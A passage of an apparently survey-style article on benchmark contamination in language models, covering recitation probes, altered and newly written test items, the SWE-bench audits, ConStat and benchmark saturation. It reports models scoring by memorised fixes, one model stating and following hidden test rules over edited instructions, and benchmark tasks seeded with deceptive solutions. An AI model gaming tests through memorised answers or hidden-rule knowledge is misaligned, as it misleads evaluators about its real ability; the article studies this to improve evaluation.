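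The full procedure performed well in simulations but detected no contamination in real models. On Pythia models and matched texts from the Pile, all four comparisons were negative. Braun drew no conclusion about WikiMIA, because the groups could be told apart from the texts alone. The most demanding trial used a 1.4-billion-parameter model that Oren and colleagues had trained on data containing part of the PIQA benchmark. They had chosen the included items at random, so the remaining items were an ideal reference set. Braun tested versions with 7 and 50 copies of each item, using either the full item or only the question.

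One of the four comparisons, for 7 copies, gave p = 0.0075, but 50 copies gave no significant result, even though memory should produce a stronger effect with more copies. Braun then found that the baseline depended on a random division of the reference items, and that repeating the division changed the result more than the chance variation the test had allowed for. With this uncertainty included, the p-value rose to 0.0745, and Braun reports no detection in any model. Even if the method worked, it would have limited use, because few benchmarks have a suitable reference set and a developer could remove the trace without removing the memory.

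### Asking for the missing part

Text that a model writes can be more direct evidence of contamination. Golchin and Surdeanu gave a model the first part of a benchmark item and asked it to complete the rest. If the completion matches the original word for word, the model was probably trained on it. This assumes that the rest is hard to guess, which is reasonable for a long and unusual story but not for "What is the capital of France?", where the first five words leave few likely endings. A model may also have memorized an item but paraphrase it or refuse to recite it.

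Deng and colleagues hid one of the wrong options in a multiple-choice question and asked the model to fill it in. Knowing the subject helps a model find the right answer but should not reveal which wrong answers the question writer chose.

In *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models*, Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues (2026) applied this test to Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. They compared three older benchmarks with three new ones that language models had written from textbooks. To make exact matches meaningful, they used only questions whose options were numbers, formulas or phrases of at most five words. They hid a random wrong option and showed the model the question and the options before it.

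All three models guessed correctly much more often on the older benchmarks, which suggests they had seen them before. But they also correctly guessed some of the incorrect options in the new benchmarks, which they could not have memorised. Islam and colleagues suspect that patterns in the options helped. For example, 40 is an obvious guess after 10, 20 and 30. Gemini 3.1 Pro had also written the new questions, so it may have been good at predicting its own choices.

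The success rate on new items is therefore a better baseline than zero if the new items are as predictable as the old ones. If the older benchmarks have more regular options, the model would succeed more often on them even without contamination.

### The SWE-bench Verified audit

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming tasks from public projects. Each task gives the model a description of a bug and the code from before the fix. The model writes its own fix, and hidden tests check it. Because the projects and the benchmark are public, the original fixes can easily end up in a model's training data. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an automated attempt to find out whether this had happened.

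GPT-5 questioned three models: GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. For each task, it received the identifier, the description, the reference fix and the tests. It had 15 turns to extract details from the model being tested, adapting its questions to the replies. It could also write the opening words of the model's reply. Another model judged how much new information each reply contained. Because GPT-5 had the answer and might give it away, a second judge checked the strongest cases, and people reviewed the examples OpenAI published.

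OpenAI concluded that all three models had seen some of the tasks or their fixes. The published examples differ in strength:

- **Gemini 3 Flash** received only a task's identifier. It reproduced the changes to two patterns for checking usernames, along with the correct line numbers.
- **GPT-5.2** received a hint that the program should not query the database when the username was missing. It wrote the exact new condition, which also covered a missing password. The hint had not mentioned passwords.
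- **Claude Opus 4.5** named the right file and function and quoted a comment and the code below it. The reference fix deleted those lines, so they had been in the public project before anyone fixed the bug. The model may have memorised the project without having seen the fix.

OpenAI does not report how many of the 500 tasks gave strong evidence of exposure, so the audit shows that exposure occurred but not how much it raised any score. An examiner with 15 turns per task is also more likely to find a leak than one with a single question, so the method is good for showing that leaks exist. But its success rate would not be comparable with that of a simpler probe.

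The article also examines errors in the benchmark. OpenAI selected 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 82 tasks (59.4%). In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests required implementation details that a correct fix did not need. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the task description had not mentioned, and another 5.1% had various other problems. These percentages do not measure contamination, and they do not apply to the whole benchmark because OpenAI deliberately chose tasks that were difficult for o3.

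The two findings are still connected. In one flawed task, the tests import a function called "get_annotation", a name that isn't in the description. A good programmer would probably choose another name and fail, while a model that has memorized the original fix would pass. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only", and the model wrote in its reasoning that this parameter was added to the web framework Django in about version 4.1.

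If the 82 flawed tasks were impossible without such knowledge, the highest legitimate score would be 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%. Further gains would soon have depended on memorized fixes, and OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

### Letting a base model write on

A base model, which has been pretrained but not post-trained, continues whatever text it receives. Testers usually give it a few solved examples and a new question, then cut off its output after the answer. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) let four base models keep writing until they reached a length limit, then checked whether the extra text contained other items from the same test set.

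An item counted as leaked only if the model reproduced the entire question, all the options or other accompanying text, and the reference answer (for programming tasks, the benchmark's own solution). The text could differ in capitalization and spacing, but paraphrases did not count. The examples and the question in the prompt did not count as leaked items either. This avoids the main weakness of completion tests, because the prompt contains no part of the item that the model goes on to write.

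| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | Hy3-preview-Base | MiMo-V2.5-Base | ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 9.1% | 6.7% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| OpenBookQA | 0% | 0% | 0% | 85.4% |
| GSM8K | 0.8% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 80.1% |
| GPQA-Main | 0% | 0% | 0% | 34.6% |
| MMLU | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 0.5% | 6.9% |
| MATH-500 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

ERNIE, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, answered one HumanEval problem and then wrote out the next four in their published order, with their solutions. It also reproduced a spelling mistake, "examble". On OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, 14 of the next 15 questions it wrote were complete matches. Coincidence cannot plausibly explain this. The correct order also suggests that ERNIE trained on copies of the benchmark files, which is the kind of contamination the ordering test is designed to detect.

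A model can sometimes reproduce a benchmark example exactly without having seen it in training. WinoGrande, a test of common sense, contains pairs of sentences that differ by one word and have opposite answers, so a model that sees one sentence can easily write the other. All four models, including the two with few matches elsewhere, reproduced between 12.6% and 14.4% of WinoGrande. Qin and colleagues do not regard these matches as evidence of a leak.

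### An adjusted score and its limits

Qin and colleagues also recalculated each benchmark score with every leaked item marked wrong. They call the result the Anti-Hack score:

adjusted score = (1/n) Σ (1 − dᵢ)yᵢ,

where yᵢ is 1 if the model answered item i correctly in an ordinary test, and dᵢ is 1 if the probe detected that item as leaked. The total number of items, n, stays the same. These are the averages over 20 benchmarks:

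| Model | Original | Leaked items marked wrong | Same, if reciting the question alone counts as a leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | 77.95 | 76.48 | 74.45 |
| Hy3-preview-Base | 79.86 | 78.55 | 76.41 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Base | 80.01 | 75.03 | 71.06 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base | 85.17 | 68.55 | 60.93 |

ERNIE falls from first place to last after the adjustment, which counts every leaked item as wrong. In the earlier mixture formula, this means dropping cm and keeping only (1 − c)a. On HumanEval, ERNIE's score drops from 100% to 3.66% because the probe flagged all but 6 of the 164 problems as leaked. The adjusted score therefore does not estimate what ERNIE would have scored without the leak.

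The published figures allow another comparison. Dividing the adjusted score by the share of items without a detected leak gives the model's accuracy on those items:

| Benchmark | ERNIE's original score | Leaked items marked wrong | Accuracy on items with no detected leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 98.6% | 14.2% | 97% |
| GSM8K | 91.2% | 17.2% | about 86% |
| GPQA-Main | 59.2% | 32.8% | 50% |

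By this measure the leak added 9 points on GPQA-Main and little more than 1 on OpenBookQA. These estimates are uncertain because the leaked items may have been easier or harder than the rest, and because a model that can recite 85% of a file has probably seen the other 15% too. If it has, the accuracies in the last column are too high.

The adjusted score is best read as a lower bound and the original score as an upper bound. ERNIE's average without the leak would then lie between 68.55 and 85.17, a range that includes the adjusted scores of the other three models, so the data do not establish that ERNIE is the weakest of the four. If the probe missed any leaks that helped the model, the true score could be even lower than the adjusted one.

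The probe can undercount leaked items, as it did on HumanEval+, which uses the same problems as HumanEval with more tests and some different reference solutions. ERNIE could recite 98.8% of the questions, but the probe counted only 6.1% of the items as leaked because the solutions did not match word for word. The adjustment therefore lowered the score only from 84.76% to 78.66%. The calculation can also overcorrect, because it still subtracts the WinoGrande matches that the researchers consider innocent. These account for about a third of the 1.5 points that DeepSeek's model lost.

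### Reciting hidden test rules

Unlike base models, which keep writing, post-trained models usually stop after their answer. A tester can check these models for knowledge they could not have got from the task. Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker (2026) did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of computer tasks graded by hidden tests.

According to Qin and colleagues, Schaeffer and Räuker found that the model stated rules from the hidden tests as if they were part of its instructions in 23.3% of attempts. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, never did so. When they edited a task to contradict one of these rules, the new model kept following the old rule. This is stronger evidence of contamination than the percentage, since a model that was only guessing at a sensible requirement should have followed the edited task.

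Qin and colleagues repeated part of the study on Terminal-Bench 4.0, with one attempt at each task. An automatic judge looked for rules that were in the hidden tests but not in the instructions or in anything the model had read while working. It found such rules for 9 of 63 tasks with the newer model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, and 1 of 63 with Kimi K3. The researchers then asked each model directly to list its instructions, and wrote the beginning of its reasoning for it. The judge then found hidden rules for 34 of 66 tasks with Kimi K3.1 Pro and 6 of 66 with Kimi K3.

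When asked to harmonise a melody in the style of a Bach chorale, Kimi K3.1 Pro listed the exact vocal ranges that the hidden test would check for the four voices, although the task did not give them. This could be a lucky guess, because music textbooks contain conventional vocal ranges. A second case is harder to explain as a guess. While calculating a result in a food chemistry task, the model considered an extra correction, then rejected it because it claimed its instructions forbade it. The instructions did not forbid the correction, but the hidden test accepted the uncorrected value.

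If the benchmark worked as intended, the model could not have opened the test files during the task, because Terminal-Bench 3.0 kept them on a separate system. Models had internet access but were told not to look for solutions, and the judge's check of what the model had read makes a search during the run less likely. This suggests that the model learned about the tests in training, but it doesn't show how. The model might have read the tests or summaries of them, or practised the tasks and learned which results earned a reward.

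The percentages are less certain than the examples. They come from an automatic judge, and the few cases with Kimi K3 could be false positives, good guesses or signs of a smaller leak. The percentages also don't measure how many extra tasks Kimi K3.1 Pro solved because it knew the rules.

### Disagreement and negative results

Detection methods often disagree about the same model. Habibi and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Samuel, Zhou and Zou that found very low agreement between them, and conclude that no reliable standard exists. Some disagreement is expected because the methods measure different things. A model trained on paraphrases might get a high CoDeC score but pass the ordering test and reproduce no benchmark text, while one trained on the original file might be flagged by all three methods. Low agreement is a reason not to rely on any single method, but it does not weaken evidence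 as specific as a reproduced spelling mistake.

A negative result is hard to interpret when a test misses many contaminated models. Suppose half of all models are contaminated with a certain benchmark, and a test detects 30% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the clean ones. Among 200 models, 70 of the 100 contaminated ones and 95 of the 100 clean ones would pass. A model that passed would still have a 42% chance (70 in 165) of being contaminated, compared with 50% before the test.

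For most methods, nobody knows the real detection rate on a modern model. Braun's probe detected no contamination in a model that had seen each test item 50 times. In Qin and colleagues' experiment, no model produced a complete MATH-500 item, but ERNIE recited 2% of the questions without the reference answer. Post-training can also stop a model from reciting texts that still help it answer questions.

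Braun recommends stating a detection floor with every negative result. This is the smallest number of copies of a benchmark in the training data that the method would detect at least 80% of the time. To find it, researchers have to train similar models on known numbers of copies and run the same test on them. A negative result could then rule out 20 or more copies, for example, but not five.

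## Comparing scores on altered and new items

Testers can also change the questions and see whether the score holds. If the score comes from the intended ability, it should hold as long as that ability is still enough to answer the questions. It will fall if it comes from memorised answers or from a cue that the change removes.

This approach measures how much of a score depends on familiar material, which most searches and recitation tests cannot do. It does not show where the familiarity came from, because a leaked item, a shortcut and heavy practice on one format can all produce the same drop. Other causes can produce a drop too:

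drop in score = lost familiarity + added difficulty + stricter grading + chance.

Only the first term is a reason to doubt the original score, so treating a drop as evidence of memorisation means assuming that the other three terms are small.

### Contrast sets

In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Artzi and colleagues (2020) had experts make small changes to test items from ten datasets, usually altering the right answer. An original item and its altered versions form a contrast set. For film reviews, the experts changed as little as possible to reverse the opinion. BERT's accuracy fell from 93.8% on the original reviews to 84.2% on the altered ones. The largest decline, about 26 points, was on DROP, a dataset in which many questions require counting or arithmetic.

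People scored about 94% on both versions of the reviews, so the altered reviews were not harder to understand. The edits may still have introduced their own cues, such as "awful" in the negative reviews.

Gardner, Artzi and colleagues also reported how often a model got every item in a contrast set right. For BERT on the reviews, this was 77.8%, which adds little to the separate accuracies of 93.8% on the original reviews and 84.2% on the altered ones. Each review had one altered version, so if BERT's errors on the two were independent, it would get both right 0.938 × 0.842 = 79% of the time.

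Edits that change the right answer are especially informative because a tester can check whether the model still gives the old answer. A paraphrase does not allow this check, because a model that recognises the reworded question can repeat the memorised answer and be correct.

### New numbers in old problems

Editing items by hand is slow, so Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) automated it in *GSM-Symbolic*. They turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates with variable names and numbers, then generated 50 versions of each. They tested 25 models on the resulting 50 sets of 100 problems. Most models scored lower on the new versions than on the originals, with drops ranging from 0.3 points for GPT-4o to 9.2 for an early Mistral model. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. Scores also varied a good deal between the 50 sets, which the researchers took as a sign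 that the models were matching patterns rather than reasoning.

*Towards More Rigorous Evaluations of Language Models* (Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov, 2025) objects that the variation between sets is about what chance would produce. If a model has an 80% chance of solving each problem, the standard error of its score on 100 problems is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 4 percentage points. About 95% of its scores should fall between 72% and 88%, even though it is equally good at every version.

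Chance also affects the comparison with GSM8K, since the original score comes from only 100 problems. If a model solves half of them, the standard error of that score is about 5 points, so a drop of 9 points is less than two standard errors. Most of the scores dropped, but all the models took the same 100 original problems, so the 25 results are not independent.

The new numbers were also often larger. In one original problem, a child has 62 toys and the answer is 14. Its template draws the total from 100 to 500 and the answer from 85 to 200, so it can never produce the original numbers. Adding larger numbers is harder, especially for a small model, and this could explain part of the drop without any memorisation.

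In a second experiment, Mirzadeh and colleagues added irrelevant details to problems. One problem asks how many kiwis someone picked over three days and mentions that five of them were smaller than average. Several models subtracted the five. OpenAI's o1-preview lost 17.5 points on such problems and the worst-affected model lost about 65, drops far too large to be explained by chance.

These drops fit the definition of a shortcut. In school mathematics problems, nearly every number in the text is needed for the answer, and a model can learn to use them all. But a pupil who learned from the same kind of exercise might make the same mistake. Testing people on the same items would show how much of the drop is particular to models. The models tested date from 2024, so the size of the drop is not a guide to current ones.

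### MaxxBench

*MaxxBench* (Lo and Lo, 2026) applied the method to coding agents, starting from DeepSWE, a set of 113 programming tasks. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, DeepSWE's tasks were written from scratch and their solutions were never submitted to the public projects involved, which limits contamination. Lo and Lo changed the requirements or the starting code of 89 tasks and updated the reference solutions and tests to match. One change required lowercase file names.

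*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated the comparison in November 2026 with two models, using the same software for the original and altered tasks:

| Model | Original tasks | Altered tasks | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 83.8% | 68.0% | 15.8 points |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 75.8% | 62.5% | 13.3 points |

Each model had four attempts at every original task and two at every altered one. If all of them produced a valid result, that makes 356 and 178 attempts. The standard error of the difference between two proportions is

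SE = √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ ).

For Kimi, the standard error of the drop is √(0.838 × 0.162 / 356 + 0.68 × 0.32 / 178), or 4.0 points, so the drop is about four standard errors. For DeepSeek, the standard error is 4.3 points, and the drop is about three standard errors.

The formula assumes that every attempt is independent, but an agent that solves a task once will usually solve it again. If all attempts at a task had the same result, there would be only 89 independent observations on each side. The standard error of Kimi's drop would then be 6.3 points, and the drop would be 2.5 standard errors. DeepSeek's drop would be 1.9 standard errors. However, both versions of the benchmark use the same tasks, and an altered task is likely to be hard if the original was, which reduces the standard error. An exact figure would require the results for each task, but chance is unlikely to explain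 all of Kimi's drop.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* attributes the drops to "benchmaxxing", its term for optimising a model toward a benchmark without training on the test items. A developer might, for example, train on similar tasks or guess what the tests reward. This may explain the drops, but scores could also fall because an extra requirement makes a task harder or because the new tests are stricter than the old ones.

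Stricter tests alone can lower scores by about this much. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote additional tests for SWE-bench Verified and ran them on 11,041 solutions that the original tests had accepted. The new tests rejected 2,184 of them, or 19.8%. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, although neither the tasks nor its solutions had changed. This 16.6-point drop is slightly larger than Kimi's on MaxxBench.

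Comparing the two models does not explain the drops either. Kimi's drop was 2.5 points larger than DeepSeek's, but the standard error of that difference is about 5.9 points even if all attempts were independent. We would expect similar drops if the altered tasks were harder, but also if both developers had optimised for this kind of task.

The failed solutions would be more informative than the scores. A solution that meets the old requirement but ignores the new one suggests that the agent was working from memory, while a failed attempt at the new requirement suggests that the task was too difficult. This is why Kimi K3.1 Pro's behaviour on the edited Terminal-Bench task was convincing evidence that it was working from memory.

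### New problems from the same recipe

An altered item still resembles the original, so a model may benefit from having seen the original even when the answer has changed. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) avoided this in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* by creating a new test, GSM1k. It has 1,205 problems in the style of GSM8K, written by people without help from language models.

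The comparison depends on GSM8K and GSM1k being equally hard. Zhang, Da and colleagues matched the number of solution steps and the size of the answers, and checked that people solved about as many problems from each set in a fixed time. They also showed people four problems from GSM8K and one from GSM1k, and asked them to pick the odd one out. People chose correctly about 22% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

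Some models scored up to 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. With more than 1,200 problems in each set, the standard error of the difference is at most 2 points, so an 8-point drop is not due to chance. Several model families showed a drop at almost every size, while the leading models of the time showed little or none. Harder problems alone would not easily explain this pattern, since they should have lowered the scores of all models of similar strength.

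The researchers also found that models that gave a higher probability to the text of GSM8K tended to have larger drops, with a rank correlation of about 0.6. This links the drop to familiarity with the original items, though much of the variation between models remains unexplained. Even the models with the largest drops could solve many of the new problems, so their inflated GSM8K scores still partly reflected real ability.

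Few new benchmarks match the old one so carefully, and some are harder on purpose. The coding company Cognition released a second version of its benchmark of realistic programming tasks in October 2026. According to Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), the reference solutions change 67% more files and 89% more lines than those in version 1.1, and the code they belong to is 25% larger. The grading criteria are also stricter. Every model in Cognition's comparison scored lower:

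| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 points |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 points |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 points |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 points |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 points |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 points |

A harder test can separate models that scored similarly on an easier one, so these unequal drops do not by themselves prove contamination. A reader who did not know that the tasks were harder might take them as evidence of it.

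Scores can also be lower on new items because these contain more errors than old ones. Experts checked a random sample of the textbook questions that Islam and colleagues generated and found wrong answers in 3% of the machine-learning questions and none of the finance questions. Islam and colleagues cite error rates of 5% for GSM8K and 6.5% for MMLU. They also had experts check questions that a strong model had got wrong, since these are more likely to have mistakes in the reference answer. Each problem took about 24 minutes to check, so checking a whole benchmark this way would take a lot of expert time.

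### Correcting for difficulty

Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024) proposed a correction in *ConStat*. If the new items are harder, other models should lose points on them too, and the losses of those reference models show how large a drop to expect:

1. Test a group of reference models on the original benchmark and on the new items.
2. Fit a curve, H, that predicts a model's original score from its score on the new items.
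3. Test the suspect model on both sets.
4. Subtract the predicted original score from the actual one.

The excess is

δ = original score − H(score on new items).

Resampling the test items and the reference models shows how much δ would vary by chance. Dekoninck and colleagues treat a clearly positive δ as contamination. They define contamination by its effect on the score, so their method needs no evidence about the training data.

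The FrontierCode scores illustrate the calculation. Most of SWE-2's 26.1-point drop is not suspicious, even though it was the largest drop and Opus 5.5 fell only 9.1 points. The three models closest to SWE-2 on version 2.0 scored between 24.3% and 28.6% there and between 47.0% and 47.6% on version 1.1, so a model with SWE-2's score on version 2.0 should have scored about 47% on version 1.1. SWE-2 scored 50.0%, about 3 points more. With so few reference models, an excess that small could easily be due to chance or a difference in the models' strengths.

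The choice of new items determines what an excess means. Dekoninck and colleagues compare scores on the original benchmark with scores on paraphrases of its items, new items of the same kind, and another benchmark for the same task. A model that memorised only the exact wording should show an excess in all three comparisons. But a model that learned to solve every item from one generator, as Olmo did when Spiesberger and colleagues trained it on murder mysteries, may show an excess only against another benchmark.

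ConStat found large excesses in several popular models, including ones from the Mistral, Llama and Yi families. But it can only detect inflation greater than that of its reference models. If a leak raised every reference model's score by 10 points, the curve would include those 10 points, and a suspect model with the same inflation would have an excess of zero. This is plausible for an old benchmark with copies all over the web. Clean reference models are hard to find because few developers publish their training data.

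### Items newer than the model

A model cannot have trained on a problem written after its training data ended. LiveCodeBench, which Jain, Han and colleagues introduced in 2024, contains programming contest problems labeled with their release dates, so that a tester can compare a model's accuracy on problems released before and after its training cutoff.

Scores might also fall because the contest problems got harder, but comparing models with different training cutoffs can help check this. Harder problems should lower every model's scores from the same month, whereas if leaks inflated the earlier scores, each model's scores should drop after its own cutoff. Jain and colleagues found that one DeepSeek model did much worse on problems released after September 2023, when the model came out, and that GPT-4o did worse on those released after November 2023, its cutoff. The different dates point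 to exposure more than difficulty.

This protection lasts only if someone keeps adding problems. Version 6 of LiveCodeBench ends with problems from April 2025, so it contains nothing new for a model whose training data runs into 2026. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (2026) reports that leading agents score at or near the ceiling on that version. The dates still show which problems could have been in an older model's training data, but they no longer help distinguish a current model's ability from its prior exposure to the problems.

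The same six agents' scores were spread much more widely on EsoLang-Bench, which asks for programs in four unfamiliar languages. The wider spread may be due to the languages' unfamiliarity or to their difficulty, since such languages are often awkward to write in. Either way, EsoLang-Bench shows differences between agents that LiveCodeBench no longer shows.

LiveBench, from White, Dooley and colleagues (2024), regularly replaces its questions. It draws on recent mathematics competitions, research papers and news articles, and delays publishing its newest questions. Replacing questions makes it less likely that models have trained on them, but it also makes scores from different editions hard to compare. If a new model scores 5 points higher than last year's model did on last year's questions, the new questions may just be easier. To compare the two models, the tester has to run the old one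 on the new questions, which may be impossible because companies withdraw old models.

A new question can also be an old kind of problem. A contest problem from last week can share its algorithm with one from ten years ago, and you couldn't tell this from its release date. Many of the CodeForces duplicates that Spiesberger and colleagues found shared an algorithm in this way.

### SWE-bench Pro

When OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified because of memorised fixes and faulty tests, it recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark of larger coding tasks. The tasks come from the histories of public and private software projects. A model has to make a change that passes new tests without breaking anything else. On the 731 tasks in the public part, the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

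OpenAI then audited this benchmark too, as *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. Software agents with access to the project's code investigated each one, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, 27.4% of the public part. Separately, five engineers examined each flagged task and identified 249 as broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation.

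Some of the faults lower scores and others raise them. As in SWE-bench Verified, some tests require details that the task does not mention. Others check too little, so incomplete solutions pass. The engineers considered insufficient checking the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the review by software agents.

The engineers' figures imply that a model would score 75.3% (100 − 34.1 + 9.4) if it passed every sound task and every task with insufficient tests, but no others. The top reported score, 80.3%, is 5 points higher, so that model must have passed at least a fifth of the remaining tasks, whose tests or descriptions were unfair to a correct solution. It could have done so by following the project's usual conventions, by luck, or by remembering the original change.

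Developers had already seen signs of memorisation. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, notes that OpenAI's launch page for GPT-5.5 in April 2026 mentioned evidence of memorisation beside its SWE-bench Pro score. Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4.7 included a similar footnote about problems that its memorisation checks had flagged. Neither footnote shows how much of the 57-point rise came from memorisation. Models also became much better at programming during those months, and the audit was not designed to separate that improvement from memorisation.

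Scores on the valid tasks alone would help. Ganhotra notes that outsiders cannot calculate them because OpenAI published its overall findings but not its verdict on each task. He argues that every leaderboard should include the results of its audits and leak checks, and a second score on any cleaner subset.

### Keeping the items private

Some or all of the tasks in several newer coding benchmarks are private. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) contains 100 tasks written by practising engineers, 24 public and 76 private. Before using a task, Pigott checked that the reference solution received full marks and the unchanged code received none. Nearly half of the tasks also include deliberately lazy or deceptive solutions that the grader must classify correctly. Such checks address the kind of fault that OpenAI found in SWE-bench Pro.

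Splitting a benchmark this way also allows a later test for leaks. If the public tasks enter training data, scores on them should rise faster than scores on the private ones. But only a large leak would be detectable. For a model that scores 67%, roughly the top result so far, the standard error of the difference between average scores on 24 and 76 tasks could be as high as 11 points, even if Pigott ran every task many times. The gap would have to exceed about 22 points to be distinguishable from chance. Partial credit makes the scores less variable, which would reduce the required gap somewhat.

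Specific Labs' *Real-SWE Benchmark* (2026) goes further by using code that has never been public, licensed from the companies that own it. The best of its eight combinations of model and software, Claude Fable 5.1 running in Claude Code, succeeded in 38.8% of its attempts. The benchmark has only ten tasks, with eight attempts at each, so the standard error is between about 5 percentage points, if all the attempts were independent, and about 15, if every attempt at a task had the same result.

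The gap between that 38.8% and a score of 80% on public code does not measure contamination, because company code has undocumented rules and connections between services that many public projects lack. The tasks include billing, tax calculations and moving customers between systems. Keeping a test private protects its items from leaking, but does not make it better matched to a public test.

### Do private benchmarks last longer?

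A benchmark is saturated when it can no longer distinguish the best models. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied 60 text benchmarks and found high or very high saturation in 29. Private benchmarks were about as saturated as public ones, and the researchers warn designers not to rely on secrecy alone.

They based their measure on the gap between the best score, s₁, and the fifth-best, s₅:

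saturation = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE.

A value near 1 means that the top five models' scores are too close to tell apart. SE is the standard error of the gap, calculated with the square root of the number of items instead of the number itself so that a few very large benchmarks would not dominate the results.

Suppose the best model scores 90% and the fifth-best 85%. On a benchmark with 400 items, the formula uses √400 = 20 as the number of items, which gives a standard error of 10.4 points and a saturation of 0.79, classed as high. On 10,000 items, the same scores give a saturation of 0.32, classed as moderate. Akhtar and colleagues report that test size is one of the most consistent predictors of saturation, but the formula produces part of that relation.

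Age was the other consistent predictor. Of benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those over five years old. This trend was not statistically significant, though age had a consistent effect in a model that included the other properties. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age. Multiple-choice tests were no more saturated than tests with open-ended answers.

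The result for private benchmarks is weak evidence because the sample contained only four of them, compared with 56 public ones. If two of the four were saturated, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 7% to 93%. Private benchmarks could therefore take much more or much less time to saturate than public ones without the study detecting the difference. Akhtar and colleagues also measured saturation at a single point in time and did not track how quickly each benchmark reached it.

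A better sample might well confirm the finding, because keeping a benchmark private doesn't stop models from improving or developers from training on similar tasks, and both contribute to saturation. Akhtar and colleagues regard saturation as good news when a benchmark is valid, since it means that models can do the task. If its items have stayed private, a private benchmark near its ceiling is therefore better evidence of ability than a public one with the same scores, though its designers should still expect to replace it.

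### ARC-AGI-3

Designers can also choose a format that is new to models, rather than write new items in a familiar one. The ARC Prize Foundation did this with ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026. The benchmark consists of small interactive environments, similar to video games, with no instructions. The player has to work out the controls, the rules and the goal by trying actions. According to the foundation, people could solve all the environments, while frontier models scored under 1%.

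Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79% on the standard setup by November. The low scores in March were therefore a poor guide to what models could do eight months later. They were also weak evidence that models had got their high scores on other benchmarks by memorisation, because ARC-AGI-3 tested abilities that most others did not.

A model could not score 79% on new environments by recalling answers alone, since each environment has its own rules. But the format was familiar by November, and developers had had eight months to build similar games and train models on them. Such practice could teach a model how to explore an environment and test its guesses, which would be a real skill, though perhaps one limited to games of this type.

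A test in another unfamiliar format would help show how far the skill extends. Researchers could also use Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' method and give a model from March the same practice before retesting it. If it caught up with the newer model, the rise would mostly reflect practice with the format. If it remained far behind, the newer model would have improved in some broader way.

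## Does success on familiar material count as ability?

The case for doubting a benchmark score has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Developers and readers treat the score as evidence of an ability that extends to unfamiliar cases.
2. The model's training data contained the test items, their sources or the patterns they share.
3. Exposure to such material can raise a score without giving the model the ability.
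4. For a closed model, outsiders do not know how much of the score came from this exposure.
5. Therefore the score alone does not establish the ability.

The model may still have the ability, and other evidence could show it. Spiesberger and colleagues take a similar view of recent progress on reasoning benchmarks. They worried that people would misread their search of Olmo 3's training data as "debunking" language models. They describe the gains as confounded rather than illusory, because real improvement and exposure to test-like text both contributed and the scores do not separate the two.

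Even a private or newly written benchmark may resemble training data, because keeping the items secret leaves their sources and question formats public, as Angulo and colleagues pointed out. Outsiders can sometimes put limits on the effect of exposure, though the limits may be wide. For Baidu's ERNIE, they ran from about 69 to 85, a range wide enough to move it between first and last place among four models.

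### Most real use is familiar

One objection to this argument is that unfamiliar cases matter less than assumed. An accountant who asks a model to check invoices does not care whether the model was trained on thousands of similar ones. Developers can therefore aim to bring every common task into the training distribution, and a score on familiar tasks would then measure how well the model does what most users want.

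Spiesberger and colleagues accept this as a valid position but give two replies. The first is that developers should say so openly. Under empirical risk minimisation, the usual theory of machine learning, developers choose the model with the lowest average error on a training sample and use separate data to estimate its error on new cases. A developer who has trained on material equivalent to the test no longer has separate data. The score may still show how well the model handles those tasks, but the developer should not present it as a measure of general reasoning.

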